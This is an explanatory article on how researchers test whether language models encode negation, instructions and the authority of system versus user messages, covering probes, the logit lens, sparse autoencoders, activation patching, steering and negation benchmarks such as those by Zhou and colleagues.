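# Whether language models encode negation, instructions and authority as internal representations

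## What the question is, and how a language model works

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes, for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. People type sentences with "not" in them, give commands, and sometimes give commands that conflict with the chatbot operator's earlier instructions. The replies mostly take account of all this, though they also go wrong in odd ways. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the network forms internal representations of negation, of the command and of the authority behind it, or whether it is enough to describe the network as a device for estimating the next word. An internal representation here means a state that carries information about something and that later steps of the computation use as information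 about that thing.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Mammal" is a good continuation, but without the "not", "frog" would be. In a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each independently make "Italy" more likely, and their effects add up. Zhou and colleagues point out that negation doesn't fit this pattern, because "not" can go with any concept and so favours no animal by itself. The network has to combine it with "amphibian". It might do so by forming a state that represents "not an amphibian", or by a cruder mechanism that suppresses the words "amphibian" would otherwise make more likely.

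A user might write "Reply in French" and then ask about the weather. The model should write the whole reply in French. It may form an internal state from the instruction and use that state at every later step. But once the reply contains a few French words, those words on their own make more French likely, so the instruction may have little further effect. A reader can't tell from the French text alone which of these happened.

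Finally, instructions from different sources can conflict. The company that runs a chatbot might write "Reply only in English" in a system message, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's text without showing them to the user. The user then gives a similarly worded command, "Reply in French". If the model replies in English, the cause might be an internal state that marks the company's command as having higher authority. It might also be that the English command came first or contains the word "only".

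### From text to a probability

Before the network processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens to 12 words for the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. The model's vector for one token position at one layer is called an activation. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

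Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head gives every available position a weight and brings over a weighted mix of the information there. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). The MLP is a feed-forward network that transforms the activation at a single position and has no access to the others. Information about "not" can therefore reach the position of "amphibian", or the final "a" of the prompt, only through attention heads.

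Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the name for this running sum is the residual stream, a picture that later papers usually credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the end of the stack the arithmetic is simple:

final activation = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

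The model predicts the next token from the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model rescales the final activation at that position and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a raw score called a logit. Since the final activation is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the rescaling is held fixed. For example, one attention head may add to the logit for "frog" and a later MLP may subtract from it.

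A function called the softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and that the amphibian prompt produced these invented logits:

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
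| frog | 3 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| mammal | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| bird | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a component that reacts to "not" adds 1.5 to the logit of "mammal", the probability of "mammal" rises to 0.59 and "frog" drops to 0.36. If it adds only 0.5, "mammal" rises to 0.35 and "frog" is still the most probable at 0.57. In the second case, "not" has had an effect, but the most probable answer is still wrong.

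To write more than one token, the system picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. After the system appends "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while the model runs. Only the text and the activations change. Any difference that adding "not" to a prompt makes must therefore show up somewhere in the activations. Nobody in the dispute denies this, but they disagree about what form the difference takes.

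### How a predictor comes to take orders

Developers begin with pre-training. They feed the network text (over 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the weights to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. Nobody needs to label the negations or commands in the text. If the network learns to handle "not" in a special way, it is because doing so reduced the prediction error.

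The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, including commands. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model produced "The small dog crossed the road", which is a plausible continuation but not a translation.

Instruction tuning changes this by training the base model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The model still predicts one token at a time, but training now corrects only its predictions of the response tokens, with the instruction as context. A model trained on enough different tasks also follows instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on, so it seems to have learned something more general than those tasks. Later stages of training use rankings of competing responses and, in areas like mathematics, automatic checks of the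 answer.

A chatbot also has to distinguish the parties to a conversation, so its chat format marks each stretch of text with a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own turns) or tool (results from a search engine or another program). In the format OpenAI has published for its gpt-oss models, each message consists of a marker token, the name of the role, another marker, the text and a closing marker. This format has a fifth role, "developer", which carries what most other systems put in the system message. The documentation ranks the five roles for when instructions conflict, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

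That ranking is an instruction hierarchy, an intended order of priority. In this format, the software joins the whole conversation, including the system message, into one sequence of tokens. The marker that opens a message is also a token in the vocabulary, number 200006. For the company's "Reply only in English" to outrank the user's "Reply in French", the network must have learned in training to infer their priority from the few tokens in front of each.

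### Two descriptions of one system

The probability-engine view starts from a correct description of language models. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes them as mathematical models of how tokens are distributed in human text. On this account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to follow that string, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. "Little star" is an equally good answer after "Twinkle twinkle", where there is no fact to get right. The model does the same thing both times. One can extend the argument to "mammal" in the amphibian prompt: the model has estimated that the word is a likely continuation, and saying that it "understands 'not'" explains nothing further. Jurafsky and Martin also write that answering questions and following instructions is "all just predicting tokens".

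Describing language models this way is useful because the description is true of every output of every such model, and because it discourages people from reading human abilities into a system built very differently from humans. Shanahan's purpose was to discourage that habit. Readers have often taken the 2022 paper to claim that language models are *merely* next-token predictors, but Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and explains that the argument was about when words like "belief" are appropriate.

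On the other side, Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that internal representations drive at least some of what these models do. The reasoning is that text contains endless combinations of "not" with other words, most of which never appeared in the network's training, so a network that tracked what "not" does to a phrase would predict the next token better than one that didn't. Millière and Buckner make the same point about grammar, arguing that training on prediction pushes the internal states to keep track of which word is the subject. On this view, the network makes its predictions partly by using internal states that stand for negation, tasks and sources.

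The two descriptions can both be true, because knowing that a system outputs probabilities tells us little about how it computes them. Yetman illustrates this with the well-known charge that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences it has seen. If the charge describes the task, it is close to trivial and leaves the method open. It can also be a claim about the method, that the model draws its outputs from a huge table of remembered patterns. A multiplication table and a procedure for multiplying give the same answers up to 12 × 12, but only the procedure gives an answer for 13 × 12. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from the training objective that a model does nothing but predict tokens.

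A real conflict begins when the probability-engine view also claims that no state inside the model stands for "not", the task, or the source of a command. Shanahan (2022) makes at least one claim of this kind, that the bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This claim goes beyond advice about which words to use, and experiments can bear on it.

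### What would count as an answer

Whether language models represent a feature such as negation depends on what "representation" means. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for any state between input and output, and in that sense the models do represent negation, because they have such states. Yetman also requires that the state carry information about the feature, that the system be able to use that information, and that the state help cause behaviour that deals with the feature reliably. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printing works had in stock. A driver uses the information about the streets to find the way, but not the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

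This leaves three separate questions about "not", an instruction or a role: whether it affects the model's behaviour, whether an observer can read it from the activations, and whether the model uses what the observer can read.

Even a behavioural test can give different results depending on the measure. Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negating word, each pair with one answer that suits the plain prompt and one that suits the negated prompt. On the negated prompts, Llama-3.1 gave the higher logit to the right answer 50.5 percent of the time, which is about chance. Yet in 97.4 percent of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the odds between the two answers in the right direction. The model almost always reacts to "not", but the shift is often too small to put the right answer ahead, as in the table above, where "frog" stays in the lead.

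To find out whether a feature is readable, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the feature from the activations alone. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews this method. At the position of the word "not", the embedding already identifies the word before any layer has run, so detecting it there with a probe shows almost nothing about how the model treats negation. It is more interesting if the activation at "amphibian" or at the final "a" differs in a way that correlates with the *meaning* of the negated phrase.

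To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected, given what they supposedly represent. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammatical number. A probe can detect from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, which shows only that the information is there. But when researchers erased that information, models got worse at making the verb agree with its subject, which is evidence that the models had been using it.

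The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A model may respond to "not" through a state that a simple probe misses. Its activations may encode the role of every message even though the role has no effect on which command the model follows. And because the logits are sums, one component may carry "not" to the last position and raise the logit for "mammal" while another raises the logit for "frog" by more. An experimenter could then read the negation from the activations and show by intervention that it changes the logits, even though the model still outputs "frog".

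## How researchers test for an internal representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into experiments. The first two, information and use, are close to Yetman's conditions for a representation. The third is that an activation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

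The third criterion matters because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by editing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, changing nothing else in it, and checking whether BERT now classifies the sentence as grammatical. The same test would help explain why a model answers "frog" to the amphibian prompt. If editing the activation from "affirmative" to "negated" produces "mammal", the model had misrepresented the phrase. If the activation already encoded "negated", the error occurred in a later step.

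Philosophers disagree about whether to require the third criterion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that under Fred Dretske's definition a state can carry only true information, so carrying information cannot by itself account for error, though other definitions are looser. Yetman drops the third criterion because it isn't needed to diagnose a representation, and also objects to defining representation relative to a single task, because the resulting claims generalise less. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for beliefs, but asks that they also be coherent and uniform. All of them still require that a representation be used, as does Nicholas Shea, who takes representations to be internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and take part in processes that serve a task.

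### Fitting a linear probe

To fit a probe for negation, a researcher collects sentences, labels each one "negated" or "affirmative", runs them through the model and saves the activation at one layer and one token position. The researcher then fits a classifier to most of the saved activations, keeping the model's weights fixed, and scores it on the rest. A linear probe consists of a direction v and a threshold. It multiplies each number in the activation h by the corresponding number in v, adds the products to get v·h, and labels the sentence "negated" if v·h is above the threshold.

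There are three common ways to choose v. Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the negated sentences and μ₋ that of the affirmative ones. The simplest choice is the difference of means:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The second corrects this for covariance:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is a matrix that records how much the numbers in the activations vary, separately and together, among sentences with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. The third method, logistic regression, starts from a formula for the probability of a label and adjusts v and a constant b until the correct labels are as probable as possible:

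probability of "negated" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + b)))

Logistic regression can classify well without finding the direction along which the model encodes the feature. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give the example of a model that encodes truth and an unrelated property along directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts v away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated property. The difference of means points along the truth direction, provided the unrelated property varies independently of truth. The covariance correction also tilts v, and it gives the same direction as logistic regression when data is unlimited and both classes have the same spread.

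A high score on new sentences satisfies Harding's first criterion. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may encode the feature in a form that no single direction captures. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The researcher may also have picked the wrong variable. The survey describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy on this network, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99 percent.

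### What a probe can pick up instead

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task from the labels without the language model having done any of the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained a second probe to predict these meaningless tags. The only way to succeed is to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

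selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network used to probe activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.3 percent on real parts of speech and 92.8 percent on random tags. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task but only 71.2 percent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26 points. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though scoring 71.2 percent on random tags still takes a lot of memorising.

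*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If that were so, the probe should succeed whatever activations it received. In practice, a probe can recognise the word more easily from some activations than from others, so selectivity measures the activations as well as the probe. The paper reports a probing method that scored 74.48 percent on random labels, which would make it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

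A probe can also rely on a surface feature that correlates with the label. If most negated sentences in the data are longer, a probe that detects only length will appear to detect negation. Early truth probes, for example, failed on sentences containing "not", which suggests they had learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

Researchers often check a probe by shuffling the labels and training it again. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, did this with probes that predict whether a model will follow the system message or the user. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, where chance is 0.5. This rules out a training procedure that finds patterns even in random labels. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and surface features of the prompt, so it can't show whether a probe relies on those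 features. To test that, the researchers trained a classifier that saw no activations, only which instructions were in conflict, how they were worded and which side gave which. It reached 0.80, and the best activation probe reached 0.97. The activations therefore added 17 points over surface features, much less than the probe's 47-point lead over chance.

*Conditional probing* (2021) builds such a baseline into the measurement by measuring how much better a probe does with the baseline and the activation together than with the baseline alone. If the baseline were the embedding of "not", detecting the word would not count as an improvement. Researchers can also shuffle labels only among examples that share the surface feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning,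 because position alone predicted much of the result. All 50 of its main probes still beat the shuffled version.

It is often better to remove the surface feature from the data itself by using matched text, such as pairs of sentences that differ only in the negating word. Marks and Tegmark worried that their truth probes were detecting probable text, so they also trained probes on sentences that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and probability did not match, so likelihood alone could not explain how well the truth probes worked.

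Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to the emotions of people in photographs. In the equivalent test on a language model, a simple probe of the activations of a copy of BERT with random weights still predicted, with some success, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, and a probe can use what is left. Comparing a trained network with a random one removed some false findings and made others much smaller.

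### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Two other ways of reading activations need no labelled examples. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

logits at layer ℓ = output matrix × rescaled activation at layer ℓ

For the amphibian prompt, "frog" might lead at layer 15 and "mammal" might overtake it at layer 22 (both numbers are invented). The lens shows when a candidate word gains support, but it reveals only information that already favours particular tokens. A state meaning "exclude the category named next" might favour no token until a later layer combines it with "amphibian". Earlier layers may also store information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers a variant called the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation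 for each layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into many candidate features. It first expands an activation of perhaps 4,096 numbers into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = max(0, W·h + b)

rebuilt h = D·f + c

Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in f. The penalty forces the autoencoder to represent each activation with few features. Each column of D is the direction for one feature, which a researcher names by looking at the texts where it is most active. Lee and colleagues describe two well-known examples: a feature for words beginning with "w" in a small model, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the activation of the bridge feature made Claude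 write about the bridge.

This method can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, but the names researchers give them are guesses. A feature that is active on "not" might stand for negation or just for the word. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features, concepts that split into several features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable even in networks with random weights.

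### Patching activations

The remaining methods change activations, to test whether the model uses what they carry.

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Marks and Tegmark used "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the same text with "Toronto", each after two examples that ended in TRUE or FALSE. They ran the Toronto prompt and saved every activation. Then they ran the Chicago prompt, replaced the activation at one position and layer with the saved one, let the later layers carry on from there, and recorded how far "TRUE" had gained on "FALSE". They repeated this for every position and layer. One can express the result as a share of the full difference between the two prompts:

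effect = (patched − original) / (other prompt − original)

An effect of 0 means the swap made no difference, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole prompt. In Llama 2 13B, three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the last position. Under the logit lens, the third group already decoded to words like "true", so it held the answer. The first group probably held the city's identity. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the second held the truth of the statement, but patching couldn't establish this, because it shows where a difference matters and not what the difference means. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of prompts. To study negation, one might pair "An animal that is not an amphibian" with "An animal that is also an amphibian", which keeps the tokens aligned, but "also"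 adds its own meaning, so the effect may not come from negation alone.

Path patching narrows the question to one route through the network. Because the input to any component is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can swap a single term of that sum for a single receiving component:

new input = old input − sender's old output + sender's output on the other prompt

Path patching changes the output that one component receives from another, while every other component receives the sender's original output. If an attention head carries information from "not" to "amphibian", path patching can test whether a particular later MLP depends directly on that head's output. There are so many possible routes that researchers usually test only the ones they already suspect.

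If patching or deleting a component has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Networks often contain several routes that can produce the same behaviour, and when an experimenter disables one, others may compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this redundancy as the main difficulty for causal methods, because several incompatible explanations can then fit the same experiments. A positive result can also mislead, because patching only part of an activation sometimes turns on a normally inactive route, and the output then changes as predicted but for the wrong reason.

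### Steering, and why an accurate probe may not steer

Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model writes:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the added vector v. If v encodes negation and the model uses it, adding v to the model's activations on an affirmative prompt should make the model answer as though the prompt contained "not".

Taking v from the most accurate probe can fail, even in a tiny example. Suppose there are eight sentences, each with an activation of only two numbers (all values are invented). The four negated sentences have the activations (1, 0.9), (1, 1.1), (3, 0.9) and (3, 1.1), and the four affirmative ones have the same values with minus signs. Suppose also that the later layers depend only on the first number, and that the logit of "mammal" minus the logit of "frog" equals that number. The model then answers all eight correctly.

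The class means are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the difference of means is (4, 2). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of only 0.01, and the two vary independently. The covariance correction divides 4 by 1 and 2 by 0.01, which gives (4, 200). This puts nearly all the weight on the second number, which separates the classes more cleanly but has no effect on the output. Logistic regression, run for long enough without restrictions on v, gives a third direction, proportional to (1, 0.9). The table shows the effect of scaling each direction to length 1 and adding it with α = 4 to the average affirmative activation. Without this addition, the model has a logit gap of −2 and answers "frog".

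| Probe | Direction | Sentences classified correctly | Logit gap after steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.89, 0.45) | 8 of 8 | 1.6 | mammal |
| Covariance-corrected | (0.02, 1.00) | 8 of 8 | −1.9 | frog |
| Logistic regression | (0.74, 0.67) | 8 of 8 | 1.0 | mammal |

The first two directions are about 62 degrees apart but classify these sentences equally accurately. The covariance-corrected probe reads a number that correlates with negation but that later layers don't use. If the later layers had depended on the second number instead, adding any of the three directions would have changed the answer.

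In real models, too, a direction that classifies statements well can steer the model poorly. Marks and Tegmark took directions from statements about cities and added them to Llama 2 13B's activations as it processed false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference-of-means direction moved the model 77 percent of the way towards treating the false statements as true. The logistic regression direction moved it only 13 percent of the way, although the probes had classified these statements about equally well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that the direction that best separated their activations steered poorly.

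Sometimes probes can read a signal, but no tested direction reliably steers the model. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small model to solve number puzzles by trial and error. By the end of its written reasoning, probes could predict whether the final answer would be right with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with probe directions, mean differences or directions optimised for correct answers did not reliably improve its answers. In one of the better settings, 5 of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. The model may never use the signal, but this result doesn't prove that, because a state can register that a search has gone wrong without containing the right next move.

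A successful steering result also needs controls. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, a difference-of-means direction taken from likely and unlikely nonfactual text moved the false statements 70 percent of the way to being treated as true. Truth and likelihood nearly coincide in those statements, so the truth direction's effect on them is weak evidence that it encodes truth rather than likelihood. A large α can also make the text incoherent. Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted only coherent replies because, with one of their settings, an automatic checker marked 27.6 percent of replies as following the system message even though 98.3 percent of all replies were repetitive loops.

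Harding adds two requirements. First, an intervention on one property should leave information about others roughly intact. Researchers can check this with further probes and by comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. Second, the output should change in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent after a singular subject, and a researcher erases the information about number. If "is" and "are" end up at 50 percent each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99 percent, the researcher has damaged something else.

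### Distributed alignment search

Patching a whole activation transfers all the information in it, so researchers use distributed alignment search to look for the part that plays a particular role in a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this method, in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects.

A researcher first writes down the algorithm, for instance: decide whether the phrase is negated, store the answer in a variable N, then choose an animal inside or outside the category accordingly. Next come two inputs, a base such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and a source that contains "not". If one runs the algorithm on the base but takes N from the source, it outputs "mammal". The search then looks for a way to rotate the activation, so that swapping a few of the rotated numbers between the two runs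 has the same effect on the network:

1. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace the first k numbers of the base result with those of the source.
3. Multiply by the inverse of R and let the network continue.

Training adjusts R, but not the network, to make the algorithm's output as probable as possible over many such pairs. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs for which the network's top answer matches the algorithm's. A high score looks like strong evidence because it reflects both what the variable stands for and whether the network uses it.

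However, it depends on restricting R to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if R can be any reversible mapping, including a non-linear one, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, so that an activation identifies the entire input, and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. An unrestricted mapping can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply an activation that produces that answer. The fit then comes from the mapping, so the experimenter learns nothing about the network.

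They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. Their test used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A flexible non-linear mapping scored 100 percent even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Rotations scored close to 100 percent only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

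Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, possibly by extreme overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the random models scored 100 percent on held-out sentences, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough protection. A comparison with a random network would have exposed the problem. Restricting the mapping to rotations also avoids it, but that restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and the circular representation of the days of the week shows that this is not always true.

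## How a model combines "not" with the words it negates

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested how BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, handles "not". It compared the probabilities BERT gave to "bird" and "tree" as endings for sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negated ones, where it still ranked "bird" above "tree". The sentences were modelled on a 1983 experiment that found a similar pattern in people. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain produces an electrical response that tracks how well the word fits its context, and this response also favoured "bird" after "not".

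In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into more than 42,000 factual sentences, each with a blank for the model to fill. BERT and other models of the time ranked the candidate words almost the same with and without "not", and the correlations between the two rankings were mostly above 85 percent. The larger version of BERT filled in "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot".

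They also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. It filled in about 90 percent of the blanks correctly in sentences it had seen, but only 20 percent in new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. So the network could learn negation, but it hadn't learned it by filling in blanks.

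One problem with these tests is that people rarely write sentences like "A robin is not a", which almost any noun would make true. Ettinger also tried 16 items from a later experiment, some of them more natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very". The larger BERT ranked the true ending above the false one in all of the natural negated sentences and in none of the less natural ones. Ettinger suspected that BERT had seen more sentences like the natural ones in training.

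Later benchmarks found the same problem in models other than BERT. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, asked models to judge nearly 400,000 statements. Flan-T5, the most accurate model in their main comparison, scored 94.6 percent on affirmative statements with a randomly substituted word, such as "Bills are commonly part of human bodies", but only 6.2 percent on the negated versions, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies". Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that larger models completed negated facts wrongly more often than smaller ones. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, propose that answering a negated question takes two skills. As models grow, they get steadily better at answering the plain question, but they stay poor at telling the negated question from the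 plain one and then improve abruptly. Until that happens, a model gives the same answer to both questions, so getting better at the plain question makes it worse at the negated one.

### Reacting to "not" without getting the answer right

These benchmarks all score the model's output, but Zhou and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the model. They wrote 81 questions, used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, and put each into four templates to get their 648 pairs of prompts. The negated prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", have many natural answers, and the affirmative prompts replace "not" with "indeed".

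If the two answers in a pair are "mammal" and "frog", everything depends on the gap between their logits:

gap = logit of "mammal" − logit of "frog"

The three measures are:

accuracy on negated prompts = share of pairs where gap(negated) > 0

accuracy on affirmative prompts = share of pairs where gap(affirmative) < 0

sensitivity = share of pairs where gap(negated) > gap(affirmative)

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is −5 with "indeed" and −1 with "not". "Frog" is about 148 times as probable as "mammal" in the affirmative prompt but only 2.7 times as probable in the negated one. The pair counts towards sensitivity even though "frog" is the wrong answer to the negated prompt.

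Like Llama-3.1, the other five models that Zhou and colleagues tested had poor accuracy and high sensitivity. All six were base models with roughly 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy (%) | Negated accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 |
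| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 |

The result doesn't depend much on the choice of "mammal" and "frog". When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several suitable answers for each prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose somewhat, to between 52.8 and 64.2 percent, and sensitivity stayed above 97 percent. When they replaced the answers with random tokens, the average shift was almost never as large.

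Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts a tiny shift as much as a large one. Some of the shift may also come from the word "indeed", which could itself make "frog" more likely. The measure shows that the models respond to the difference between the two prompts in the right direction, but a model could do that without any internal state that represents "not an amphibian".

### Suppression or construction

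Zhou and colleagues consider two ways in which a model might get from "not an amphibian" to "mammal".

Under *suppression*, the word "animal" raises the logits of many animals, and the model then lowers those of the amphibians. This requires only a representation of "amphibian" and a way to subtract its effect. Earlier interpretability research found attention heads that similarly lower the logits of the tokens they attend to.

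Under *construction*, the model first builds a single state for "not an amphibian". That state, together with "animal", then raises the logits of mammals, birds and other non-amphibians. The model would therefore represent "not an amphibian" as well as "amphibian", which is much closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a model represents negation.

Both would produce the same answer in the amphibian example, so behaviour can't separate them. They can also operate together.

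### From "not" to an answer in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B must first combine "not" with the word it negates, such as "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues saved the activation at the last token of the negated phrase in every layer, reduced the activations to the two dimensions along which they varied most, and fitted a linear probe to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. By layer 4 of the model's 32, the probe classified almost all held-out prompts correctly.

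On its own, this is weak evidence. "Not" stands just before the phrase, so an attention head that copies nearby words could make "not" readable at the phrase. The plots suggest that "not" shifts the activations for different phrases in roughly the same direction, as if the model had added a "not" vector to an "amphibian" vector. But simple addition wouldn't be enough to produce "mammal".

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the layers that carry this information to the last position. Attention heads with nothing useful to bring over tend to put their weight on the first token of the text, a start marker with no meaning. To disable a head, they therefore allowed it to attend only to that token and the current one, which prevents it from bringing over anything from "not an amphibian". This should disturb the model fairly little, because the last position already gives those two tokens between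 64 and 80 percent of its attention on average.

Researchers disabled attention at the last position in a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14. They also used path patching, in which they ran the negated prompt but replaced the attention outputs in some layers with those from the affirmative prompt, and counted how often a right answer became wrong. The results pointed to the same part of the network.

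Patching and disabling attention complement each other. A patched output might add support for "frog" as well as remove the effect of "not", so either could explain a changed answer. Disabling attention adds nothing from the affirmative prompt, so if accuracy falls, the model must have been using something those heads carried.

To find out what the heads carried, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the last position. The outputs favoured "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean", as one would expect from construction. There were also signs of suppression. When the phrase was about Europe, the tokens with the lowest logits included "Europeans" and "europe".

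They then used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check this across the whole dataset. Among the ten tokens that each attention output in layers 10 to 18 raised most, it found at least one related to the negated concept in more than 80 percent of the examples. Among the tokens that the outputs lowered most, it found words related to the original concept in more than 30 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model both constructs the negated concept and suppresses the original one, and that construction plays the larger part.

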